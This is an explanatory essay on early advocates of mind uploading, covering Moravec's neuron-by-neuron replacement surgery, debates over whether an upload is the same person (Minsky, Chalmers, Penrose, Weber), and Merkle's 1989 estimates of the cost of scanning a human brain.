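# Early Advocates of Mind Uploading: Moravec, Minsky, Merkle and the Extropians

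## What uploading meant and where the idea came from

Mind uploading is the proposal to copy the working organisation of a person's brain into a computer, which then runs as that person. The running copy is called an upload. It would remember the person's childhood, recognise their friends, and see and act through cameras, a robot body or a simulated world. Nobody has yet uploaded a human. Between the late 1970s and the 2000s, a few engineers, computer scientists and philosophers, mostly working in the United States, developed the idea from a plot device in fiction into a proposal with procedures and cost estimates, which other people opposed.

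Their procedures all start from the cells of the brain. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends one of its own when those signals add up to enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal reaches the next, and synapses strengthen or weaken as a person learns. A simulation is a program that tracks the parts of a system and calculates, step by step, what each part will do next. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described uploading as learning to model small units of the brain and building a new computer brain from the models. On that description, uploading requires knowing how each kind of part behaves and how one person's parts connect, but not understanding how a person thinks. In the magazine article *Souls in Silicon*, the science-fiction writer Pohl and the roboticist Moravec (1993) put the count at 100 billion neurons and roughly 100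 trillion connections.

Uploading assumes that a mind is what a brain does, so a machine that did the same thing would have the same mind. An abacus and a pocket calculator are made of different materials, yet both can be used to add. If thinking is like adding in this respect, the brain's materials matter only for what they do. The assumption has two parts, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that the computer would think and feel, and the second is that it would be the person whose brain it was modeled on, rather than someone new with that person's memories.

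A sceptic can object that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. Pohl and Moravec based their argument on the fact that the brain deals only in signals. It has no sight or hearing of its own and knows only what the senses send it. They pointed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who lectured through a speech synthesiser and was still plainly Hawking. The example supports replacing a person's inputs and outputs, but not the brain itself, since Hawking's own neurons were still doing the physics.

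### Stored minds before 1988

Science fiction writers imagined putting a brain in a new body before they imagined storing a mind without its brain. In "The Jameson Satellite", a 1931 magazine story that Pohl and Moravec retold, aliens find a professor's frozen corpse in orbit after 40 million years, thaw his brain and install it in a metal body with tentacles. The earliest example of a stored mind in the online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s entry *Upload* is a 1943 story in which a suicidal man's despair, though perhaps not his whole personality, imprints itself on a supercomputer.

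In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), the Central Computer of the city of Diaspar makes bodies for the citizens and stores their minds between lives, so only a few of them have bodies at any time. The computer only stores the minds, though, and the citizens live their lives in physical bodies. By 1969 Frederik Pohl, who later co-wrote *Souls in Silicon*, had written a story whose protagonist encodes himself as a program.

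Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981) portrayed a computer network as a place where a person could live. Its hackers reach a worldwide network through terminals that both read and induce brain waves. They work there in a kind of lucid dream, where a locked file might look like a steel safe. In real life, one of them is an old woman with advanced senility. She seems extraordinarily quick in the network because she has written routines to replace the abilities she has lost, and she keeps writing more as she declines. She hopes to finish before her body dies and then go on living as her network persona. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) counted this among the possible methods of transfer and called it particularly slow and gentle. It differs from the other methods because Vinge's character writes substitutes for what her neurons did instead of copying them, so how much of her is preserved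 depends on how well she knows herself.

By then Hans Moravec's own scenario was several years old. In it, a robot surgeon replaces an awake patient's brain with simulations, about 100 neurons at a time. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) includes the full scenario, but the surviving text is a 1978 revision of an essay dated July 1976, so 1978 is the safer date for the passage. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) put the operation under the heading "Transmigration", Moravec's word for moving a mind from a brain to a machine. The 1986 version kept most of the wording and updated the surgeon's scanning equipment.

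Robert Freitas (1979) reprinted the scenario almost at once in *Xenology*, a survey of what extraterrestrial life might be like. He asked whether aliens could move their minds into durable artificial bodies, and saw no technical objection in theory. He did object to the usual scheme, in which a machine reads out the brain's contents and imprints them on a blank synthetic brain. The new being might behave exactly like the old one and notice no break, but it would be a duplicate, and the original would be dead. Freitas said he would hesitate to accept "such immortality by proxy".

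Freitas thought a gradual transfer could avoid the problem and gave two examples. One came from Jonathan Boswell, a nuclear physicist, who imagined electrodes linking an ageing patient to a synthetic brain over many years, until the two shared the work of thinking and the body's death would not interrupt it. The other was Moravec's operation, and Freitas quoted the description of it at length. So the best-known objection to uploading and the best-known answer to it were in print together by 1979, before *True Names* and nine years before Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

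### The words, the people and the texts

The idea of uploading is older than the name. Moravec wrote of "transmigration" and "mind transfer". The writer Grant Fjermedal, describing his visit to Carnegie Mellon University in February 1985, used "downloading" for what the researchers there expected. Both words were in use in 1989, when the contents page of Alcor's *Cryonics* (1989), a newsletter for people who plan to have themselves frozen at death, listed an article by Ralph Merkle titled "Downloading And Uploading". Three years later, Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, opened a message to an internet newsgroup on nanotechnology by remarking that the idea of uploading repelled many people, and did not define the term. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, used it for the operation Moravec had described. By July 1997 the word was standard enough that Huang (1997), in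 *proposal*, asked fellow Extropians, members of the transhumanist movement around the philosopher Max More, to say "transference" instead, because he wanted to be moved into the machine and not merely copied.

Enthusiasts seem to have settled on the word "uploading" between 1989 and 1992. The relevant heading in *Xenology* reads "aka. Uploading", but this is weak evidence that the word was in use by 1979, because Freitas updated the online text in 2008 and may have added the gloss then.

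The advocates came from related fields. Moravec built robots, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon. By his own account, he worked for ten years, until 1979, to get one that could cross a room three times out of four, and it took five hours to travel 90 feet. Marvin Minsky, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found the field of artificial intelligence. Merkle helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and then moved to nanotechnology, the hoped-for machinery that would build or repair things molecule by molecule. Max More trained in philosophy. Robin Hanson was writing from a NASA research centre in 1992 and later became an economist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the youngest of them, was self-taught and wrote about artificial intelligence.

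The main texts are listed below. The dates of most of the articles in *Extropy*, the movement's magazine, come from the reference list in *Uploading*, Filiss's essay criticizing the idea.

- **1981.** Vinge publishes *True Names*.
- **1986.** Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, argues that a person is a pattern which a copy can carry on.
- **October 1988.** Harvard University Press publishes Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which appears in six other languages within a few years.
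- **1989.** Merkle's "Downloading And Uploading" comes out in March. In the same year he writes a technical report on what analysing a whole human brain would take.
- **1992.** David Justin Ross's "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness" appears in *Extropy*. Minsky and the novelist Harry Harrison bring out *The Turing Option*, a thriller about reading out the contents of a brain, which Minsky discussed in an interview reposted in Afflictor's *The Book Is About Ways To Read Out The Contents*.
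- **1993.** *Extropy* prints Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness", and the magazine *Omni* prints *Souls in Silicon*.
- **1994.** Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* appears in *Extropy*.
- **2000s.** Yudkowsky's moderated mailing list, SL4, takes up the argument. He named it after the highest level of his scale of "future shock".

### Keeping up, and not dying

Moravec wanted mind uploading so that people could keep up with superintelligent machines. In 1986 he wrote of the "annoying certainty" that such machines would outdo people at everything, and he offered mind transfer as his remedy. Without it, he thought, people would miss all the interesting developments.

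The certainty rested on calculations about hardware. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) started with the retina, the best-understood large piece of the human nervous system. Its million output fibres each deliver about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to match one result, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, and at that rate a supercomputer would match a brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. These dates were later than he had expected in the 1970s, when he thought the hardware might be ready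 in ten years for the price of a medium-large computer.

The rest of Moravec's argument does not depend on a date. He wrote that even machines no smarter than people would outcompete them, because the machines would cost less to make and maintain, never tire, and be able to work in open space without air or gravity. Their owners would also set them to designing better machines. Moravec didn't think anyone could stop this progress. He argued in 1978 that if the United States stopped, it would soon succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. If all humanity stopped, it would eventually face a virus or asteroid that it was too weak to respond to. This last point is a reason not to give up progress permanently, but it is a weak argument against a delay of a few decades, which is how long he thought people had before machines outclassed them.

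Moravec considered other ways to keep pace and rejected them. Genetic engineering would produce better people, but they would still be made of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperature and pressure. He also doubted that neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, could ever become much faster. Transplanting a living brain into an artificial body would fix the body but not the brain's limited intelligence. An upload would avoid both limitations. Moravec imagined a control marked "speed", set to slow during the operation so that the simulations stay in step with the remaining brain, then turned up until the person thinks a thousand times faster. The upload could also inspect and rewrite its own program. The case for uploading as a way to keep up depends entirely on these additions, because a faithful copy running at the old speed would fall behind just as the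 original did.

The other motive was escape from death, surely the more attractive one to most readers. Moravec pointed out that an uploaded mind, being a program, could be copied to tape. If an accident destroyed the machine, someone could load the tape into another, and the person would lose only the memories made since the last copy. He thought that frequent copying would make personal death mean almost nothing.

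*Souls in Silicon* promoted uploading on this ground alone. In its scenario, a patient of nearly 90 learns that he has six months to live. Surgeons open his skull, and computer experts slide a fine comb of electrodes into the corpus callosum, the bundle of half a billion fibres joining the two halves of the brain. A computer worn as a helmet monitors the signals passing through these fibres, learns to predict them, begins to add its own, and takes over as the brain fails. The patient goes back to the office and later accepts a job from NASA exploring Pluto.

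Moravec put keeping up with machines ahead of escaping death. Long life, he wrote in 1989, "loses much of its point" if people must spend it listening to their machines explain discoveries in baby-talk. The two aims can also conflict, because people who want to escape death want to remain the same person, and keeping up means changing as fast as the machines do. Moravec expected uploads to keep swapping their own skills and memories for better ones from other people, until individuality gradually wore away into a "community mind". He did not seem troubled by this, though readers who wanted immortality might be.

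People who hoped to outlive their bodies already had cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Evan Cooper and Robert Ettinger each circulated a book proposing it in 1962. A company in Phoenix froze the first person in April 1966, but she was thawed and buried before the year ended. By March 1989 the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in California, had 118 members signed up for freezing and 11 already frozen, according to its newsletter. Uploading had practical value for cryonicists because a brain too damaged to restart might still be intact enough to read. This helps explain why Merkle's first article on uploading appeared in Alcor's newsletter.

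Advocates and critics went on to disagree about identity, feasibility and whether uploads or intelligent machines would come first. The oldest dispute was over whether the upload would be the same person, as Moravec held, or the stranger with a blissful memory whom Freitas described. The dispute over feasibility was about whether anyone could scan a brain finely enough at an affordable price. Even sympathetic writers had doubts. Pohl and Moravec admitted that the corpus callosum does not directly reach the brainstem or the cerebellum, and Strout, after describing the surgeon's work, added that "the complications here boggle the mind". On the question of order, Moravec wanted uploading because he expected intelligent machines to overtake people. Hanson asked what would happen if uploads came before human-level artificial intelligence, and his answer began with cheap copying and falling wages.

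## Moravec and Minsky: whether the upload would be the same person

When Hans Moravec was in high school, another student told him that no machine could ever be truly human, according to Platt's magazine profile *Superhumanism* (1995). Moravec replied by proposing to replace a person's neurons one at a time with manufactured parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. In his later essays, a robot surgeon performs the replacement on a patient who stays awake.

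### The operation

In the 1986 version, the patient lies with an open skull beside a computer powerful enough to run a human mind but with no program yet. The surgeon picks a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface and scans its structure and chemistry without harming it. It writes a program that models the clump, starts it on a small part of the computer, and runs fine connections from the edges of the clump so that the program receives the same inputs as the cells. Patient and surgeon check that the model is accurate. The surgeon then inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain and hands the patient a button. While the patient holds the button down, the relays connect the program in place of the clump. Moravec had the patient press, release and press again, and predicted that "there should be no difference". Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection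 permanent, removes the cells and moves on to the next clump.

The operation in *Mind Children*, which Moravec reused in *After Life*, goes layer by layer. The surgeon lays a hand packed with microscopic instruments on the brain. Magnetic resonance maps the chemistry of the first few millimetres, while antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon also relies on a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built, which the 1986 text does not mention. A screen highlights any mismatch between the simulated signals and the real ones, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they almost agree. Instead of relays, this version uses electrodes in the hand. When the patient presses the button, they override the living cells and inject the program's output where those cells would have sent theirs. After the switch becomes permanent, the old tissue still reacts to its inputs but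 affects nothing else, until the hand cuts it out and sucks it away. Then the hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts again.

The endings differ too. In the 1986 version, the old body is unplugged. In the later version, the surgeon lifts its hand out of the empty skull, the body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient has a moment of quiet and dark before opening new eyes. So even the gentle method interrupts sensation, though apparently not thinking.

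Moravec gave no timetable, but a rough calculation (not his) suggests that the patient could not test each small replacement in a reasonable time. A brain of 86 billion neurons contains 860 million clumps of 100. At one clump a second, about as fast as anyone could press, release and press a button again, the operation would take about 27 years. To finish in a day, the surgeon would have to replace 10,000 clumps a second, and the patient could test almost none of them. Working in layers half a millimetre thick, with the hand travelling ten centimetres, would take only 200 rounds, but each press of the button would then replace hundreds of millions of neurons.

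Moravec offered three other methods for patients who disliked the surgery. A machine could scan the whole brain at once and build a new person "While-U-Wait". The patient could instead wear a computer, perhaps as a pair of glasses, that watched and listened for most of a lifetime, learned to imitate its owner well enough to fool friends on the phone, and took over at death. Surgeons could also splice a computer into the corpus callosum, as in *Souls in Silicon*. He was encouraged by epilepsy patients who seemed almost unaffected after surgeons had cut this bundle of fibres, though in careful tests their left hands could not pick out a brush after they had read the word "brush".

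These routes don't all preserve the same thing. The surgeon's programs copy what goes on inside the brain, whereas the mimic learns mainly from outward behaviour and could produce the right behaviour by means quite different from the brain's.

### Pattern identity

Moravec had answered Freitas's objection that the machine would hold a duplicate and the patient would be dead. He called the view behind it body identity, which holds that a person is the stuff of a particular human body and lasts only as long as that stuff continues. His own view, pattern identity, was that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, whatever machinery supports them. He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

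Moravec applied body identity and pattern identity to the matter transmitter of science fiction. The machine scans a traveller, knocking out the atoms one at a time, and sends a description to a receiver, which rebuilds the traveller from local atoms. If nobody switches on the receiver, the traveller is dead. If body identity is right, the machine kills every traveller and the receiver only produces an impostor. If pattern identity is right, the traveller moves along the beam into a new body without ceasing to exist, and if two receivers pick up the signal, both people who step out are the traveller.

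Moravec defended this last result by comparing a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message no matter how many times it is typed or printed, while "I am not peanut butter" is a second. Unlike sentences, people go on thinking, so two running copies drift apart and in time become two people. Killing either copy at the instant of arrival therefore loses no person, because everything the traveller might have done or thought is still possible. Anyone who waits a year and then kills one is "the murderer of a unique human being". In between, the loss grows with time. Moravec declined to say exactly when the copies become two people, and compared the problem to asking when a fetus becomes a person. He expected that people with a recent backup would still panic when facing death, because their instincts come from a time when everyone existed in one copy.

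Moravec judges the killing by what the world loses. That offers little to the copy who has just stepped out of the second receiver and learns that someone is about to shoot him. The comparison with a message doesn't help, because it assumes the answer. A sentence can be in many places at once, and it survives when one book burns. The two sides disagree about whether a person is like the sentence or like the printed book. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) developed the objection by imagining an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed him and spared the twin, he wrote, he would be dead. Moravec would have to deny this for as long as the two stayed exactly alike.

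The physicist Mark Gubrud attacked the word "transfer" in a guest post on Futurisms, a blog of the magazine *The New Atlantis*. He argued that transferring information means measuring one object and making related changes in another. By that account, uploading is copying a brain and destroying the original. Gubrud thought advocates avoided saying so by naming something that is supposed to move, and that Moravec's word for it, "pattern", was a stand-in for "soul". The post previewed a talk by Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher who had reached a similar conclusion even though he "would love to be uploaded".

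A commenter whom another reader called Max, evidently Max More, replied that uploading rests on functionalism, not dualism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, and that some physical system must always do it. Dualists hold that mind and body are separate. The commenter conceded that Moravec might be a dualist.

The concession was fair, since Moravec had called his essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* and wrote that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications". Mathematicians can rewrite a program until it looks nothing like the original but still gives the same results, and he thought a simulated person would survive this intact. He then wondered whether such a person needed hardware at all, since a full description of a mind already implies everything the mind will experience, and said he was "not prepared to take it any further for now". This looks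 more like a sign that the argument has gone too far than a discovery about minds, because Moravec had defined a person as a pattern and a process, and a description alone has no process.

Gubrud conceded in the comments that no objective fact determines whether a person rebuilt 200 years after death is the same person who died.

### Minsky's boat

Marvin Minsky thought that questions about whether something is still the same were always about words. In *Individual Identities*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he imagined borrowing your boat, secretly replacing every board with a similar one, and returning it. If he had replaced only one board, everyone would still call it your boat. If he had replaced them all, people would be less sure, though nobody would doubt that it would behave much as before. He then imagined replacing each of your brain cells with a chip that does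 the same work and connecting the chips as the cells were connected. The machine would think and feel as you do and would insist that it was you. Minsky wrote that whether it was right is "merely a matter of words", because "same" is always a matter of degree.

Minsky defined a mind as the way in which each state gives rise to the next, so new parts change a mind only if they change the succession of states. He also considered the objection that no copy could be complete. Brain cells sit in a liquid that conducts electricity, for example, so every cell slightly affects every other, and a network of chips would leave out many of these effects. Minsky answered that anyone who thinks such tiny differences matter must also conclude that they are not the person they were a moment ago. This argument works only if the differences have tiny effects. We can't tell from ageing whether a brain that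 lost all of these interactions at once would carry on in the same way.

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, gave a reason to expect that an upload would be the same person. He argued that brains would not work if every minute detail mattered. Living systems have evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller systems they depend on, so a copy need only reproduce enough of each part's function "to produce its important effects on other parts". The builders would still have to know in detail how each synapse relates to the two cells it joins, and how it responds to hormones, electric fields and the other chemicals around it.

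The argument gives good reason to think that a simplified copy would work, but less reason to think that the copy would be you. A brain might lose many details and keep working, but with a slightly different temperament or a few memories missing. Minsky did believe that personal details mattered. He rejected brain transplants because a person who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity.

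He also presented the ideas in his article to several groups and polled them informally. To his amazement, at least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel human lives were already too long. People asked whether five hundred years would be boring and what they would do if they outlived all their friends. His scientist friends had few such worries and said they could use many centuries. He gave no further figures, so the polls are little more than an anecdote. None of the worries he reported was about whether someone who lived that long would still be the same person.

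### What the push-button tests

If pattern identity is true, the slow operation is unnecessary, because a single scan would preserve the pattern just as well, as Moravec himself said. The operation is for people who aren't convinced, and the button lets them check during it that they are still there.

But if pattern identity is false, the check has very little value. A program that perfectly replaces a piece of brain sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient will say that nothing has changed whether or not anything has been lost. The button can expose an inaccurate simulation, which might cause a numb hand or a missing word, but it can't show what an accurate one does to the person.

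The same problem affects anything a finished upload might say. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of specialists in preserving people for later revival, one respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone keen on surviving this way would, by definition, also be keen. The respondent seemed to find this reassuring ("Identity is as identity does"), but the emulation would be just as keen even if it weren't the original person.

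The mathematician Roger Penrose thought the button might fail to reveal even crude damage. He reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990 and called the surgery one of its "more horrific passages". He argued that the cortex works so subtly that a volunteer might not notice when a small part of it stopped working. As the surgeon removed more, there would be less of the person left to notice, and awareness would pass away, whatever the computer did afterwards. Gubrud similarly argued that failing to notice a loss doesn't prove that one has survived it, since a bomb can kill people too quickly for them to feel anything.

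Penrose believed that conscious thinking depends on physical processes that no computer of the present kind can calculate. If so, the surgeon could never write an accurate program. His main complaint was that Moravec did not separate established science from "wild speculation" or tell readers that his basic assumption was in dispute. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a mostly admiring review in *The New Yorker*, also observed that Moravec took for granted that machines can duplicate minds. Leithauser suggested that an immortal human might not be human, so humanity could become extinct if people became immortal.

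Platt reported a harsher judgment from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Vernor Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

### Whether going slowly helps

Chalmers made a better case for the gradual operation than the button does. He asked what could happen to consciousness while chips replaced neurons one by one. It might vanish when a single neuron was replaced, fade over many replacements, or stay throughout. It seems arbitrary that one neuron should make all the difference. If consciousness faded, a person halfway through would see only in black and white, say, but would believe and report that everything was as vivid as ever. Chalmers found it hard to believe that anyone could function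 normally while being so wrong about their own experience. He concluded that consciousness most likely stays, but his argument fails if people could be that wrong.

Even if he is right, the upload might be conscious without being the same person as the patient. To address this, Chalmers imagined a man called Dave, whose doctors replace one per cent of his brain every month for 100 months. Each month's Dave is surely the same person as last month's, so the last one is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing one per cent of a brain, or a single neuron if the steps are smaller, can kill a person. If Dave instead dies gradually, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains may be gradually killing all of us too.

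Chalmers then imagined the operation taking hours, minutes and finally seconds. If Dave survives at every speed, he should also survive an instant scan that destroys his brain, as Moravec claimed. Chalmers was less sure of this step because of an opposing argument. Suppose the scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed. Most people would say that the man with the brain is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, and that the computer holds a copy. It is hard to see how destroying the brain would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers ended up "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, but said he would hesitate before a destructive scan. In a 2009 survey he cited, 38 per cent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a matter transmitter's passengers survive, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned toward the view that they die.

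Philosophers still treat gradual replacement as a serious challenge. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), for example, includes it among the objections that theories of a non-physical mind must address.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes an alternative to experience either vanishing suddenly or fading gradually. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear that the thing producing the pattern counts as a brain, but the pattern doesn't become fainter. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether the patient is still having the original experience, and there is no dimmer experience that the patient has failed to notice. No single neuron's replacement ends the experience, much as losing no single hair makes someone bald.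 Mogensen admits that both of his assumptions are controversial: that consciousness has vague boundaries, and that experiences are brain-wide patterns of this kind. If both hold, they defeat Chalmers's argument, but they don't show that the finished machine feels nothing.

The debate over identity returned to the speed of replacement. Wiley and Koene (2015) argued that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent, so that a person survives both or neither. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (Weber, 2025) reconstructs their argument as depending on an operation that instantly swaps every neuron for a chip. The result is the same artificial brain that scan-and-copy could produce, except that it sits a few microns from the old neurons instead of perhaps light-years away. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in its rate. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacement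 takes about 1,000 days, and Wiley and Koene saw no faster rate at which survival would plausibly stop.

Weber answered that rate does matter for ordinary objects. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is the same tree, but if something destroyed all its cells and replaced them in an instant, the result would be a new tree. On his account, identity depends on how far an object's own earlier state causes its later state, which it largely does in a slow replacement but hardly at all in a sudden one. A person could therefore reasonably expect to survive the surgery but not the scan.

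This gives Moravec's patient a reason to choose the surgeon, but Moravec could not use it himself, because both procedures produce the same pattern. It also favours the 27-year operation over the one-day operation, though few patients would choose the longer one.

Wang (2026) rejects uploading by any route because consciousness is embedded in the conditions that produce it and copying structure cannot transfer it. In Wang's view, making an upload that isn't conscious would be pointless, and a conscious upload's consciousness would belong to "it" and not to "me". This position is close to what Moravec called body identity.

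### How long the person would last

Moravec's own writings raise a problem even if pattern identity is true. If a person is a pattern, the person lasts only as long as the pattern does, and he expected uploads to change theirs all the time. Copies of one person could merge their memories, each marked with the body it came from, and different people could do the same. Because no upload would have room for all of civilisation's knowledge, he expected uploads to swap skills and memories constantly. In the long run, Moravec wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". He foresaw "transient individuals" drawn from a shared pool of traits, and thought death would matter less because someone who had dissolved into the pool could, at least for a while, come back out of it.

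In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which *Extropy* reprinted in 1993, Moravec (1992) argued that the cost of simulating a body and surroundings would push uploads to change. An upload would need both to stay sane, he reasoned, because a person floating in a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after about 12 hours. He estimated that a mind would take up less than 10^15 bits, and that the body and surroundings might take a thousand times more. Artificial intelligences would need neither. Moravec compared an upload competing with them to someone in a diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins, since the upload would have to pay for the extra memory and computing time.

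To save money, the upload might first drop the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, keeping only the details it notices. Then it might replace its innermost ways of thinking with programs bought from the artificial intelligences. The result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". The same gradual replacement that had brought the person safely into the machine would end up removing everything human about them. When Moravec presented this at a NASA conference, members of the audience questioned whether such advanced minds would still compete. If they didn't, uploads would have much less reason to make these changes.

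Chalmers thought a person could survive a complete overhaul of this kind, provided it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. Pattern identity is less reassuring, because on Moravec's account a message that changes enough is a different message. Moravec accepted this, writing in 1986 that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on the human heritage alone or together with transcribed people, since competition would shape both into the same thing. If so, uploading would only give people some more time as themselves, and would not let them keep up with the machines permanently.

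## Merkle: what it would take to scan a human brain

In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), a technical report for Xerox, Ralph Merkle proposed slicing up a dead human brain, photographing the slices with electron microscopes, and having computers trace every neuron and connection. His method relied on improved versions of equipment that companies already sold, whereas Moravec's robot surgeon would read living neurons with instruments that nobody knew how to build. Merkle thought such an analysis was "only a few decades away".

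In his report, Merkle based the case for analysing a human brain on neuroscience, medicine and artificial intelligence, not on uploading. He wrote that biologists can understand most tissues without knowing the shape of each cell, but that the nervous system works through its connections. Doctors needed to know how those connections change in illnesses such as Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. Nobody could say whether artificial intelligence would take a few years or several centuries to achieve, and he thought that analysing a brain might be faster than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch.

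Four years later, Merkle applied these ideas to uploading in the magazine *Extropy*. *Uploading* (Merkle, 1993) first argues that a brain is a material object, physics describes how material objects behave, and a computer can model physics, so a computer can model a brain. No one yet had a big enough computer or a detailed enough description of the brain. Every known way of getting the description destroyed the brain, which the courts would not allow, so he suggested waiting until the patient was legally dead. He expected short-term memory to be lost by then, but thought the rest would last a while.

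### From a brain to a wiring diagram

In 1989 researchers traced neurons by eye, and the largest reconstructions covered a few hundred cells. They had mapped the whole nervous system of one animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. No program had traced brain tissue without human help, though one had traced a bed of capillaries.

Merkle first worked out what resolution the images needed. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 0.1 micron across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). If a stain darkens the cell's membrane, a fibre cut across looks like a ring, and he reasoned that a ring is easy to make out when its line is a tenth as thick as the ring is wide. He therefore set the resolution at 0.01 micron, or 100 angstroms. Each voxel, the smallest cube the image can resolve, is then 0.01 micron on a side. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains 1.35 × 10^15 cubic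 microns, and each cubic micron holds a million voxels, so the brain contains about 1.3 × 10^21 voxels.

A machine would then cut the brain, about 7 centimetres high, into 70,000 sections, each 1 micron thick and 14 by 18 centimetres across. The largest sections anyone had made at that thickness measured 12 by 16 millimetres. Merkle saw no obstacle in principle to cutting larger ones, and suggested bracing the soft tissue against a flat plate, as a delicatessen's meat slicer does. Each section would be 100 voxels deep, and in a single picture those layers would overlap. The microscope would therefore take about 300 views from different angles, and a computer would use them to reconstruct the section's interior in three dimensions, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

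Merkle calculated the number of microscopes from the number of electrons needed. Electrons scatter at random, so measuring the darkness of a voxel to one part in 128 takes about 128^2, or 16,000, electrons, and the multiple views triple this. The whole brain needs 6.2 × 10^25 electrons. Delivering them in three years takes a steady current of 0.1 ampere, and a good microscope could supply a thousandth of that, so Merkle assumed 1,000 microscopes. Each would have 2.4 milliseconds to photograph a patch 100 microns wide, which is too short to stop and restart the specimen. He therefore imagined mounting the sections on a rotating disc, while magnetic coils steered the beam to keep the picture still.

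The raw images would take up about 10^22 bits, more than Merkle thought anyone could store within 20 years. He proposed having computers analyse the images as they arrived and keep only a "stick figure" of each neuron: its type, its branches, and about 100 bits on each synapse. For 10^15 synapses that comes to 10^17 bits, which would fit on the optical tape then on sale. But nobody could go back to the images to look for something the program had missed.

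### The price

Computing was by far the largest cost at 1989 prices. Merkle allowed 10,000 operations per voxel, a guess based on existing programs and on how much work the human visual system seems to do. The fastest specialised chip cost $406 and performed 320 million operations a second. Finishing in three years would have taken about 430 million of these chips, which would have cost $340 billion with circuit boards and other parts. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper each decade, which would cut the cost to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty.

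| Item | Assumption | Cost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and handling | 70,000 sections at $100 each | $7 million |
| Microscopes | 1,000 at $500,000 each | $500 million |
| Turning images into data | 270,000 converters, plus camera chips | $62 million |
| Storage | Optical tape and drives | up to $200 million |
| Computing | 10,000 operations per voxel | $34 million |
| **Total** | | **about $800 million** |

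Merkle concluded that the project would cost less than a billion dollars "within one to two decades". His own figures support only the later part of that range. After ten years the computing alone would still cost more than three billion dollars, and the total would not fall below a billion until about the sixteenth year.

Moravec assumed that the cost of computing would fall more slowly, a thousandfold in twenty years rather than ten thousandfold. At that rate the computing would still cost $340 million in 2009, making the total about $1.1 billion, which would drop below a billion roughly a year later. The forecast therefore hardly depends on which of them was right about computers, because by then the microscopes would be the main expense. It depends much more on work that Merkle didn't budget for. He included no wages for people to check the computer's tracing, and he presumed, without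 a detailed analysis, that a preliminary scan with light microscopes would be cheap by comparison.

### How much computing and memory a person needs

An upload would also need a computer to run on. Moravec scaled up from the retina and estimated 10^13 instructions a second. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) made a similar calculation and got between 10^12 and 10^14. Counting synapses gave a higher figure of 10^16 operations a second, based on 10^15 synapses each handling about ten impulses a second.

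His third method started from the brain's energy supply. In an insulated nerve fibre, an impulse jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Merkle calculated that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. He allowed 10 of the brain's roughly 25 watts for computing, enough for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. A person can recognise a picture in a tenth of a second, which leaves time for a signal to cross about 100 synapses in a row while travelling about 100 millimetres. That is about one synapse per millimetre, so he counted one jump as one synapse operation.

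Merkle thought this limit was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Yet the *Extropy* article uses the same method and arrives at 3.1 × 10^12, about 650 times lower. There he calculated the energy of a jump from the sodium ions that rush into the fibre, rather than from the electric charge its membrane can hold. Because the results differ so widely, the energy method adds little to the other two.

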